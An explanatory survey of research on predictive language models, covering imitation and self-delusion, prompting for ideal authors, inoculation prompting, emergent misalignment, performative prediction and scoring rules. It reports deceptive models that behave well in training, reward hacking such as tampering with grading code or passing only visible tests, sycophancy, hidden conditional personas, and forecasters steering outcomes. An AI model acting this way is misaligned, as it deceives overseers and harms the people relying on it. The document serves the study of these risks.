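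The procedure needs an expert who knows the hidden fact and can respond to any situation the model gets into. Recorded demonstrations aren't enough, because if the model's action differs from the recorded one, the record doesn't include what would have happened next. Another record that starts with the model's action may come from a task with a different θ. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence would not solve this, and Ortega and colleagues leave it as an open problem.

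Swamy and colleagues show that the counterfactual part is equivalent to an older imitation method called FORWARD. They tested a closely related method, DAgger, on simulated robots. In one task, a running robot had to reach a target speed that the expert knew, while the learner saw only whether it was above or below the target. Giving the learner its last five steps, which should help it work out the target speed, made ordinary imitation worse. It caused no sharp decline with DAgger, in which the expert corrects the learner's own runs.

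### Retraining on actual results

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) show that retraining a model on its own attempts can correct its forecasts without an expert. They tested this with a padlock that had 15 switches. The correct settings for ten switches stayed the same in every game, while the other five had random settings that only the expert knew. A small transformer trained on expert games learned that the lock opens once a player has set the last switches, and it predicted that the lock would also open after its own guesses.

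The researchers then had the model play, labelled each game by whether the lock had really opened, and trained it on these games. The gap between its predicted probability that the lock would open and the true probability, measured by KL divergence, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. But the share of games it solved rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. Retraining made the model's predictions account for possible failure, but gave it no information about the code.

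The labels are essential. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's output is added to its training data as ordinary text, retraining only confirms its delusions. Retraining then treats the model's false statements as more examples of what people write, and nothing marks them as wrong.

### Language models and their earlier mistakes

In a language model, θ is whatever information the human author had and the model lacks. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that lacks the name of a research paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so the model then treats the name in the text as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper, and builds on its guess.

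In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how a model's earlier errors affect its later answers. They gave models a long list of words with a number for each, and asked for a running total as new words arrived. They replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. They scored each step separately, so starting from a wrong total didn't count against the model. With an error-free history, very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Larger models were better at handling long histories, but not histories full of mistakes.

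This fits self-delusion if the hidden fact is how careful the author is, since a page of mistakes suggests that more will follow. It also fits simple pattern copying. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at the task instead of continuing the text. Another possibility is that the models reason afresh each time because the history leaves out their earlier reasoning.

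*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model tends to keep an earlier answer when it can see that answer and takes it to be its own. The tendency disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. The model then changed its answer 33.2 per cent of the time with the earlier answer visible and 31.3 per cent with it hidden, which is not a significant difference. Some reliance on its own earlier work is reasonable, since it saves repeating the work. But a model should, if anything, give more weight to another model's answer, because that answer is new evidence and rereading its own is not.

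Real conversations show a similar pattern. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 continue 150 logged conversations. Another model judged that faults from earlier replies had carried over in 104 of 729 turns. In one example, a user switched to a different plotting method, and the new code kept a setting that belonged to the old one. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the faults disappeared in every case they retested. This rules out length as the cause, but it doesn't show that the model relies on a reply because it seems to be its own. Only 27 of the cases involved the model repeating a false fact, which is the closest match to self-delusion.

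Language models can also behave like the conditioning model at the slot machine. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 models histories of random play on a ten-armed machine in which one action appeared many times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent action 96 per cent of the time, regardless of its rewards. The 27-billion version did so only 14 per cent of the time, though it still explored too little. After reinforcement learning, the small model's rate of choosing the most frequent action fell from 70 to 35 per cent when that action had appeared at most ten times, but stayed high when it had appeared more often.

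Further training can bring other faults. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on similar problems using rewards or expert examples. The models did about as well as standard algorithms on average, but they were more likely than models without this training to stop exploring early and fail badly.

One possible remedy is to delete mistakes from the history. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns helped models that don't reason first, but their test had no environment in which a mistake could have lasting effects. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) separates the record of a mistake from its effects on the world, and finds that deleting the record can do harm. For example, an agent that has overwritten the wrong file needs to know that it did so. This agrees with the formula for intervening, which discards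 the action as evidence of hidden facts but keeps it as a cause of what follows.

Agents often recover from their mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 agent runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60 per cent of the runs where they recovered from every error, and in 21 per cent of those where they recovered from none. Easier tasks probably account for part of this difference.

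### Confidence copied from a better-informed teacher

A recent training method called *self-distillation* closely resembles the prize-or-frog set-up. One copy of a model, the teacher, sees the solution to a problem. Another copy, the student, learns to match the teacher's output without seeing the solution.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, first measured how seeing the solution changes a model's writing. On 100 mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used words such as "wait" and "maybe" 182.5 times per answer without the solution and 8.8 times with it. They then trained the model on 800 correct answers, either all written with the solution in view or all written without it.

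| | AIME 2024 (competition problems) | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.8% | 92.2% |
| After training on unaided answers | 51.0% | 90.9% |
| After training on answers written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 65.5% |

All the training answers were correct, so errors in them can't explain the drop. The student learned to write as if it already knew the solution. But the aided answers were also about six times shorter, so the student may have learned to leave out useful working as well as expressions of doubt.

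Kim and colleagues also tried a version in which the student writes its own answer and the informed teacher scores each word. This is close to Ortega and colleagues' counterfactual signal, but the AIME score still fell by about 40 per cent. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the model's own answers raised the score from 54.7 to 56.0 per cent.

One reason is that counterfactual teaching can't teach a student to seek information the expert already has. Suppose the player in the prize-or-frog problem could look through a keyhole for a small fee. The expert never needs to look, so a student that imitates the expert never learns to. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues more generally that a student can at best match the teacher's behaviour averaged over what the teacher might know. Self-distillation did work well in chemistry, and Kim and colleagues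 think this is because the narrower range of problems left less need for doubt.

Stated confidence is easier to repair, because the trainer can measure how often the student is right. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) have the student attempt each problem several times, then train it to state its success rate as its confidence. A student that solves a problem in three of eight attempts is trained to give a confidence of 37.5 per cent, while still learning its reasoning from the teacher. This follows Ortega and colleagues' division, in which the expert guides actions and real outcomes guide forecasts. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on science questions with two forms of self-distillation, SDFT and SDPO.

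| | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 31% |
| SDFT | 97% | 49% |
| SDFT with measured success rates | 38% | 50% |
| SDPO | 94% | 81% |
| SDPO with measured success rates | 77% | 80% |

The model was already very overconfident before self-distillation, which Zhang and colleagues blame for overconfidence. Both forms of self-distillation, SDFT and SDPO, narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by raising accuracy more than confidence. Better evidence for their explanation is that changing only the confidence target removed most of the remaining gap without reducing accuracy. With SDFT, this change overcorrected, leaving the model underconfident by 12 points. It worked less well on another model, Olmo-3-7B, which was still 23 points overconfident after corrected SDPO, compared with 32 points after ordinary SDPO.

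## Prompting a predictor to imitate an ideal agent

The expert in the prize-or-frog problem exists, and the training data include examples of what that expert does. A user can also ask a predictor to imitate someone better than anyone in its data, by writing the opening of a document that an excellent and well-meaning author would be likely to finish. The opening expresses the user's wish, but the predictor uses it as evidence of who is writing.

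### A wish written as evidence

In 2023, Evan Hubinger and four colleagues examined this method at length in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", where alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. The model wrote that no single solution exists and offered generalities. When they added "ARC Technical Report" (ARC is the Alignment Research Center) to the title, the model began a report that promised a full solution.

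The new title taught the model nothing about alignment, but it made a different kind of author more likely. A predictor's output is an average over possible authors:

P(text | prompt) = Σ P(author | prompt) × P(text | author, prompt).

A report presented as having a solution may not contain one. Hubinger and colleagues say they can't tell whether the second text was the model's best attempt. The model had also received further training, so it wasn't a pure predictor.

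They compare the process that collects a model's training text to a camera pointed at the world. The model learns to predict what the camera will show, and a prompt can only specify what the camera shows, not what is true. A camera in a vault shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if a thief has taken it and put a picture in front of the lens. Similarly, the words "an honest expert wrote this" can come from a dishonest author.

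A prompt also changes what the model infers about earlier events. If someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure is probably there today. If a brilliant paper exists, something in the world must have produced it. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a capable model has to represent the wider world, because what people write depends on their surroundings. One reader found this picture of inference about hidden causes extremely strong. The researchers offer it as a way of thinking about predictors and don't claim that the network literally works this way.

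### Why a predictor might be safer

Hubinger and colleagues think a pure predictor is less likely than other capable systems to become *deceptive*, meaning that it behaves well in training only so that it can later pursue an aim of its own. Their main argument is that prediction is a simpler goal to learn. Any capable model needs a detailed picture of the world, and once it has that, "predict the next word" takes very little to specify. "Satisfy human preferences" takes much more, because the model must also learn what counts as a preference and as satisfying it.

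A deceptive model can have a simple aim and work out what its trainers want as it goes along. If training favours simple solutions, deception therefore has an advantage when the intended goal is complicated, but little or none when the goal is prediction. Training on text also rewards only predicting the next word, so it doesn't directly encourage long-term planning.

Hubinger and colleagues add that information about its own place in the world does little to help a model predict text, though a deceptive model would need it. In a comment on *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Jacob Pfau objected that this information becomes more useful as developers clean their data more strictly, since information about the cleaning helps a model predict what remains. Hubinger replied that the information does help, but less than it helps a system that acts directly in the world.

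The argument's proponents acknowledge another weak point. A predictor must also learn how events become training text and generalize this to new situations. "Do whatever gives you the most power" might be one of the simplest rules that fits the data. They conclude only that prediction presents the easiest version of the problem they know of.

### When the likeliest author is an AI

Even a perfectly honest predictor can be dangerous if it imitates the wrong author. In 1990, a reader could assume that people had played an exceptionally strong chess game, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. Hubinger and colleagues saw a hint of a similar inference, that an AI wrote the text, in GPT-3.5, which wrote an article about the future of AI and credited it at the end to "an AI writer".

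Suppose a predictor estimates that people wrote 99 per cent of the research papers it might be continuing and AI systems wrote 1 per cent (these numbers are invented). The prompt describes how good the paper is.

| Quality described in the prompt | Share of human papers this good | Share of AI papers this good | Probability that an AI is the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 10% | 20% | 2% |
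| Outstanding | 0.1% | 5% | 34% |
| Better than any earlier human work | 0.0001% | 1% | 99% |

For the middle row, Bayes' rule gives (0.01 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.34. The user wanted a better human researcher, but above a certain quality the prompt mostly selects AI systems, whose aims the user doesn't know. If one in ten of them is hostile, the probability of a hostile author rises from 0.2 per cent in the first row to 10 per cent in the last. Adding "well-meaning" to the prompt doesn't help if a hostile AI would describe itself the same way.

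The predictor doesn't need to be as capable as the author it imitates. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher trying to act as a hostile superintelligence would. Nobody should trust that researcher's advice, even though the researcher has only human abilities.

An AI that can fake evidence makes the problem worse. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of one in 10,000 that such an AI already exists, and assumes that it would produce whatever the prompt describes. If the honest explanation of the prompt has a probability of one in 100, the fake accounts for about 1 per cent of the combined probability. If the honest explanation has a probability of one in a million, the fake accounts for about 99 per cent. Asking a return-conditioned policy for an extreme score selects tampering for the same reason.

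### Ways to keep the author human

Most of the safeguards that Hubinger and colleagues propose are meant to make a human author more likely. For example, a prompt can describe a world in which a disaster has destroyed the chip factories, so nobody can build advanced AI, but some researchers continue their work. This makes a future AI author less likely, but it doesn't reduce the chance that a hostile AI already exists. Training only on older text would reduce that chance too, but would exclude much useful data.

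Developers could also remove all AI-written text from the training data, hoping the model learns never to predict it. Some would probably remain, and a hostile AI could persuade people to write what it wanted. Alternatively, the prompt could describe a world in which developers build AI by a safe method, but the user has to know of a method that the model also believes is safe.

Another option is to divide the work into modest requests. Suppose a project has three steps, and the honest explanation for each has a probability of one in 100. If the user runs the steps separately, each stays well above the one-in-10,000 level at which a fake becomes the more likely explanation. But if the user feeds each result into the next prompt, the three probabilities multiply to one in a million. Separate runs also carry a cumulative risk, because if each has an independent probability p of imitating a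 hostile author, the user should expect this to happen after about 1/p runs.

The simplest safeguard is to ask the predictor for less. Hubinger and colleagues suggest trying increasingly improbable prompts and stopping when the answers no longer improve, since going further adds risk without benefit. They don't think any prompt can safely get work that no conceivable group of humans could produce.

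The model may also treat the prompt as fiction or a joke. For example, "The Definitive Alignment Textbook" could be the title of an April Fools' post. Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding each text's true date and web address to the training data, so that a user can later specify a reliable source.

Critics have raised more practical objections. A model that recognises AI writing may imitate the weak AI systems in its data and perform worse than it could. A developer who relies on prompting alone may also need a larger model to do the same work, which could be more dangerous than a smaller model with good further training.

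### The argument that imitating humans is safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject the claim that a very capable imitator of humans would threaten human survival. Their basic argument has three premises:

- No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
- Very few humans who gained it would let humanity die out.
- An advanced system that learns to imitate humans will do so well.

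An imitator that seized control and then let everyone die would be imitating very poorly on both counts. One objection to the first premise is that no human has ever had the opportunity to seize such control, so history provides little evidence of what a person with that power would do. The conclusion then depends mainly on the second premise, which rules out extinction but not tyranny.

Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments for the opposite view. One, from David Krueger, is that "achieve X in the best possible way" is a simpler rule than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator may learn the first and pursue X without limit. They reply that the imitator has to fit all its data, and that human actions are easy to tell apart from perfect planning. An imitator trained on perfect actions could learn the wrong rule, but humans can't generally recognise perfect actions, so they couldn't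 compile such a dataset.

Another argument comes from a story by Gwern Branwen, in which a model concludes that it is a character in a tale about a superintelligence and acts the part. Cohen and Hutter point out that a human author of such a tale doesn't know how to take over the real world. A model imitating that author would therefore write a takeover story without a workable plan.

They also dispute that a hidden planner could survive inside an imitator by approving the correct answer throughout training. They write that "a rock could do that" and argue that training should therefore replace the planner with something simpler. They are less confident in this reply than in the others because it depends on how developers build the network.

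The basic argument becomes much weaker when the target is an ideal agent who never existed. The first premise gives no protection because what humans have done no longer limits what the agent would do. The second fails because the ideal agent's wishes are whatever the model infers from the prompt. The third loses its support because there are no data to check the imitation against. Even the reply to Krueger fails if the prompt asks for perfect planning, because the user has then supplied the rule that human data would have excluded.

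The reply to Branwen still holds if the model treats the prompt as fiction. The model then imitates a human describing an ideal agent, and that agent can be no more capable than its human author can make it. The output is fairly safe, but it isn't the superhuman work the user wanted. If the model treats the prompt as fact, the author is likely to be an AI. Cohen and Hutter's argument and that of Hubinger and colleagues therefore conflict less than they seem to, since both are most reassuring about work that humans could have done.

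Cohen and Hutter don't extend their reassurance to reinforcement learning, which now shapes most assistants. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe leading language models as reinforcement learners that a KL penalty keeps close to a predictor. They show that this penalty is unreliable when the predictor is a Bayesian model of a trusted person, because such a predictor can't be sure how the person would act in unfamiliar situations. Suppose that in one such situation the person would take a harmful action one time in a billion, but the predictor puts the chance at one in a thousand. The penalty for always taking that action is then 6.9 instead of 20.7, and a large enough reward will outweigh it.

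### Labels for quality

Developers can avoid depending on an imaginary author by labeling training texts as good or bad and then requesting "good" at run time, much as the laundry-folding robots receive "Advantage: positive". Tomasz Korbak and others tried this in 2023 during *pretraining*, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and Pratyush Maini and others did related work in 2025. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), this research found that adding such descriptions to the training text can improve alignment.

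A scorer's label is more dependable than an impressive title because the model has seen many real texts with that label. But the label also passes on the scorer's mistakes. If the scorer prefers confident prose, prompting for "good" text partly means prompting for confident text.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labels the quality of the evaluation instead of the quality of the answer. A model that sees how rewarded behaviour differs between careless and careful evaluation may learn to behave as an even more careful evaluator would want. The paper supports this with two deliberately small experiments, one with a subjective standard and the other with an objective standard. But asking for better evaluation than any in the data requires the model to extrapolate, which return-conditioned policies often do badly.

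### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

*Inoculation prompting* uses the request in the opposite way. Developers often have training examples that teach something useful along with something harmful. They add an instruction asking for the harmful behaviour, train on the examples as usual, and leave the instruction out afterwards. The model should then learn the harmful behaviour as a response to the instruction rather than as its default.

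Tan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English and still often used capitals. In another test, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, and after ordinary training the model answered in Spanish about 60 per cent of the time. When the instruction was added only to the Spanish examples, the trained model reliably answered in French.

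Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. Suppose a model answers in Spanish 1 per cent of the time by default and 99 per cent of the time when told to. The training penalty for a Spanish answer is −log 0.01 = 4.6 without the instruction and 0.01 with it. The capitals are surprising with or without the instruction, so the model still learns to write in capitals.

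They tested this explanation by teaching a Qwen model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. Telling the model it was Bob then worked about as well as the direct instruction at preventing it from learning Spanish. Telling it it was Alice had a weaker effect on whether it learned to write in capitals, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on four tasks. For each, they measured how strongly different instructions produced the unwanted behaviour before training and how well the same instructions prevented it after training. A correlation of 1 would mean the first measure predicts the second perfectly.

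| Task | Unwanted behaviour in the data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Making only the visible test pass | 0.57 |
| Scoring restaurant reviews | Giving higher scores when a review mentions ambience | 0.90 |
| Checking a user's maths | Agreeing with the user | 0.57 |
| Replying to Reddit posts | Insulting the other person | 0.69 |

In the coding task, one Qwen model was trained only on examples of cheating. With two of the four inoculation instructions, it still solved more problems correctly after training than before. It probably learned to follow instructions and write valid code without adopting the cheating.

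The method can be sensitive to wording. In the maths task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Two of the six models also became more likely to misbehave when asked to. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions asking for harmful advice often failed to produce any before training, perhaps because the models refused. The instruction "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better.

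### When the request leaks

The unwanted behaviour remains in the model after inoculation, and other prompts can bring it out. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Conditional misalignment* using *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely. A GPT-4.1 model inoculated with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" behaved well without a system prompt but, unlike the original model, gave harmful answers when told that it was "a maximally truth-seeking AI".

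In another test, GPT-4.1 was trained on 90 harmless-looking answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question used the same format as those answers. After inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven of ten models did so at most 1 per cent of the time. With that instruction back in the prompt, the rate was nearly 100 per cent. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often triggered the persona, which suggests that the models responded partly to the words themselves. With a different inoculation instruction, the persona appeared only when the prompt closely resembled that instruction, so the size of the problem depends on the wording.

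Leakage was smaller when GPT-4.1 trained on its own output. Dubiński and colleagues trained it on wrong trivia answers written either by GPT-4.1 itself or by another model. When the prompt included the original instruction, 12 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were harmful after training on its own answers, compared with 22 per cent after training on the other model's. Harmless variants of the instruction triggered no harmful answers when GPT-4.1 had trained on its own answers. Qwen3-32B didn't benefit in the same way from training on its own output. Dubiński and colleagues also report that Anthropic has used inoculation in reinforcement learning for its production models, where it substantially reduced emergent misalignment.

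Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, address the leakage by showing the model what to do when nobody asks for the unwanted behaviour. They pair a small set of examples containing only the wanted behaviour with varied ordinary prompts, and keep the inoculation instruction on all the other examples. In their main tests, the clean examples were 5 per cent of the data, repeated to make up 25 per cent of training.

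This reduced leakage compared with standard inoculation in all six combinations of model and behaviour, and on average it kept more of the wanted behaviour. Leakage was about as low as when 25 or 50 per cent of the data consisted of clean examples with no repeats. Putting bad examples in the clean set increased leakage considerably, but leaving some good examples in the inoculated set did little harm.

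### Are assistants still predicted characters?

Prompting works by selecting an author. Some researchers think the further training that produces a finished assistant similarly selects a character called "the assistant", and that the model still predicts what that character would say. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues thought this was plausible for many fine-tuned models but were unsure about models trained on human preferences.

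Emergent misalignment fits the idea well. Insecure code is evidence of a careless or malicious author, and a model that infers such an author will also predict bad advice on other subjects. Tan and colleagues give a similar explanation of inoculation, in which an instruction to be malicious accounts for the bad code without any change in the assistant's usual character.

The 2026 results suggest that a model can learn several characters and switch between them. Dubiński and colleagues, who call these characters "conditional personas", trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent good conversation. Fewer than 0.4 per cent of its answers to ordinary questions were harmful, compared with 25 per cent when the prompt asked for answers formatted as Python code. A developer who tested this model only with ordinary questions would have concluded it was safe.

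Dymkiewicz and colleagues found another pattern one would expect from a predictor. In the training data, they replaced up to half of the bad answers that followed the inoculation instruction with good ones. When given that instruction, the trained model then showed less of the unwanted behaviour, roughly in proportion to the share replaced, as if it were reproducing the frequencies in its data.

But these experiments trained models to imitate examples, so it isn't surprising that the results look like prediction. Some reasoning models stopped copying their own earlier mistakes, which suggests that reinforcement learning can override the tendency to continue a text in character. Cohen and colleagues' description allows for the influence of both imitation and reinforcement learning. The character view should then be most accurate where reinforcement learning has changed the model least, such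 as in situations it rarely covered.

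## Predictions that help bring about what they predict

Predictors can also change what they predict. A system can then become more accurate either by modelling the world better or by steering it towards outcomes that are easy to predict.

Researchers call this *performative prediction*. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the name comes from the philosophy of language, where a "performative utterance" is a statement that is itself an action, such as a promise. A stock forecast can move the stock's price, and bank customers may rearrange their finances to get a better score from a model that predicts credit risk.

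### A false report that scores best

Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability p that a product will run short, and shoppers respond by stocking up. The true chance of a shortage becomes

q = 0.2 + 0.5p.

The forecaster pays the squared difference between its report and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a shortage and 0 otherwise. Its expected loss is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the penalty for a wrong report. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and is largest when q is one half.

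| Report | True chance afterwards | Loss from error | Loss from unpredictability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Only a report of 0.4 matches the true chance of a shortage once shoppers have reacted to it. But a report of 0 has the lowest loss, although the true chance is then 0.2. This false report happens to prevent some shortages. If the formula started at 0.3 instead of 0.2, a report of 1 would have the lowest loss, and it would raise the chance of a shortage to 0.8.

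### What scoring rules can and cannot do

A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster who can't affect the outcome gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. Squared error is proper, and so is the logarithmic score that developers use to train language models. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on these rules assumes the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, and that John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that proper rules can reward manipulation when the forecast does affect the outcome.

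In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a report honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. For every strictly proper scoring rule, they found cases where only one honest report exists and a dishonest one scores better. Under mild assumptions about how forecasts influence the world, the best-scoring report is almost never an honest probability between 0 and 1.

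This happens because a small inaccuracy in the forecast adds very little to the loss. Lowering the shortage forecast from 0.40 to 0.39 adds 0.000025 to the loss from error but removes about 0.001 from the loss due to unpredictability. For squared error with two outcomes, however, the error is at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from one half. In the shortage example, that limit is 0.25 and the actual error is 0.2.

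Sometimes more than one forecast would be honest. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example of a newspaper that forecasts a bank run, announcing a probability of 10, 60 or 90 per cent would make that the actual probability. But under their formula, the newspaper minimises its expected squared error by announcing that a run is certain, which raises the probability of a run to 94.6 per cent. The expected squared error is then 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the honest forecast of 10 per cent.

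For yes-or-no questions, the designer can keep the error as small as desired with a scoring rule whose stakes rise exponentially with the reported probability. But such a rule might have to pay an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that guarantees a small error in this way has this problem. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can give that guarantee. They also simulated 948 random worlds with five outcomes, scoring reports by squared error. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities averaged 0.10.

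### Setting predictors against each other

A decision-maker can avoid some of this self-fulfilling effect by asking the predictor what would happen under each available action. The forecasts then affect the outcome only through the choice of action, but this gives the predictor an incentive to influence that choice.

Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, uses an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm to explain the problem. Action 1 leads to a good outcome half the time and action 2 a quarter of the time. If the predictor is honest, the decision-maker takes action 1 and the predictor's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If it reports that action 1 succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, the decision-maker takes action 2 and the predictor's expected score rises to −0.56, because the result of action 2 is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the decision-maker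 always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this with a single predictor.

Hudson's remedy is to use at least two predictors and reward each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. A predictor then gains nothing by steering the decision-maker towards a predictable action, because doing so raises every predictor's score equally. The decision-maker considers only the most favourable forecast for each action, then takes the action that looks best.

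The proof starts by showing that every predictor's expected total is zero in equilibrium, where none can gain by changing only its own report. Suppose both predictors report that action 1 succeeds 20 per cent of the time. The decision-maker takes action 2 and both receive a total of zero. If one of them switches to the true figure of 50 per cent, the decision-maker takes action 1. The accurate predictor then scores −0.69 and its rival −0.92, so switching gains it 0.22 and the shared false report was not an equilibrium. Overstating a bad action's chance of success fails in a similar way, since a rival can gain by reporting the true figure for that action without changing the choice.

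Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this form give the guarantee, so designers are unlikely to get it by accident. The main proof assumes that all predictors know the true probabilities. These rules give predictors no strict reason to be accurate about actions that nobody takes, although large errors there would let a rival improve its score.

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring with small networks that forecast eight possible outcomes for each of eight actions. With ordinary scoring, the networks became very accurate about the chosen action by steering the choice, while their accuracy across all actions fell sharply. The decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Zero-sum scoring raised both kinds of accuracy and improved the decision-maker's results. It also removed steering from networks that had already learned it. The fastest version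 compared two slightly different forecasts from the same network, which suggests the method tolerates some disagreement between predictors.

### Whether ordinary training rewards steering

In experiments, Hudson deliberately included the forecast's effect on the decision in the training signal. Ordinary supervised learning leaves this effect out and, as *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out, assumes a fixed data distribution. This kind of training compares forecasts by how they would have scored on the outcomes already in the data, and does not reward a forecast for changing those outcomes.

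In the shortage example, if a model reports 0.4, shortages occur 40 per cent of the time. The best report for those records is 0.4, so training doesn't change it. If a model reports 0, shortages occur 20 per cent of the time, and retraining raises the report to 0.2, then to 0.3, 0.35 and eventually 0.4. Ordinary training therefore moves away from the report with the best score and towards the honest one. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures of this kind lead to honest reports under suitable conditions.

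Honesty doesn't guarantee a good result, though. In the bank example, retraining ends at 10 per cent if the first forecast is below 60 and at 90 per cent if it is above. Retraining may also never settle. Hudson describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent, which cuts their actual risk from 90 to 20 per cent. If the model forecasts 90, the patients get extra care and the new data show a risk of 20. Once retrained, the model forecasts 20, the next patients get no extra care, and the risk in the data returns to 90. A model that optimised its score would report exactly 70, just too low to trigger the care, and 90 per cent of the patients would die. Hubinger and colleagues warned in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

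Several kinds of training do reward steering. Reinforcement learning does so if it scores each published forecast against what happened afterwards. In the shortage example, a report of 0.3 has an average loss of 0.23 and a report of 0.4 has an average loss of 0.24, so training favours 0.3. Selection between models can have the same effect. In population-based training, developers train many models at once and regularly replace the worst fifth with copies of the best. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) explains that this can select directly for models that change their own data. According to Hudson, steering can also come from economic competition between models, and from models that search through possible reports for the one with the best expected score.

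A related problem arises when a model forecasts its own success. If it is rewarded only for accurate confidence, it can get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) avoids this by adding a reward for being right. If an answer has probability q of being correct and the model reports q as its confidence, squared error alone gives an expected reward of −q(1 − q), which is highest when q is 0 or 1. Adding one point for a correct answer changes this to q², so the expected reward always rises as the answer becomes more likely to be correct.

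Some people worry that training a model only on past data could still produce a planner, because a planner would be the best predictor of a complicated world. It might predict honestly during training, then use its predictions to steer events once they had influence. Others reply that a half-formed planner would sometimes try to steer during training by mistake and lose accuracy, and training would then correct it. This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary training would build such a planner step by step. It is less reassuring about a planner that can already tell when its forecasts matter, because that planner would behave in training just as an honest predictor would.

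### Expectations about AI systems

A language model's expectations about AI are a special case, because a model that expects the assistant it is portraying to deceive with probability p will deceive with probability p. In the notation of the shortage example, q = p, so every estimate comes true and the model's own conduct never provides evidence against it. The estimate is based on evidence about how AI systems behave, as a belief should be, but like a desire, it also determines what the system does.

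Text about dangerous AI could therefore help produce dangerous AI, a possibility known as *self-fulfilling misalignment*. In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues reported an early test in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means earning reward in ways that violate the intent of the task. The researchers trained models on invented documents that described Claude, Anthropic's model, as either prone to reward hacking or free of it, without showing any examples. In their largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent after training on documents that described Claude as prone to it, and fell to 3.5 per cent after training on documents that described Claude as free of it. Realistic further training removed nearly all of the worst effects, such as tampering with the code that graded the model's answers. Some weaker effects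 remained, including a tendency to agree with users' politics.

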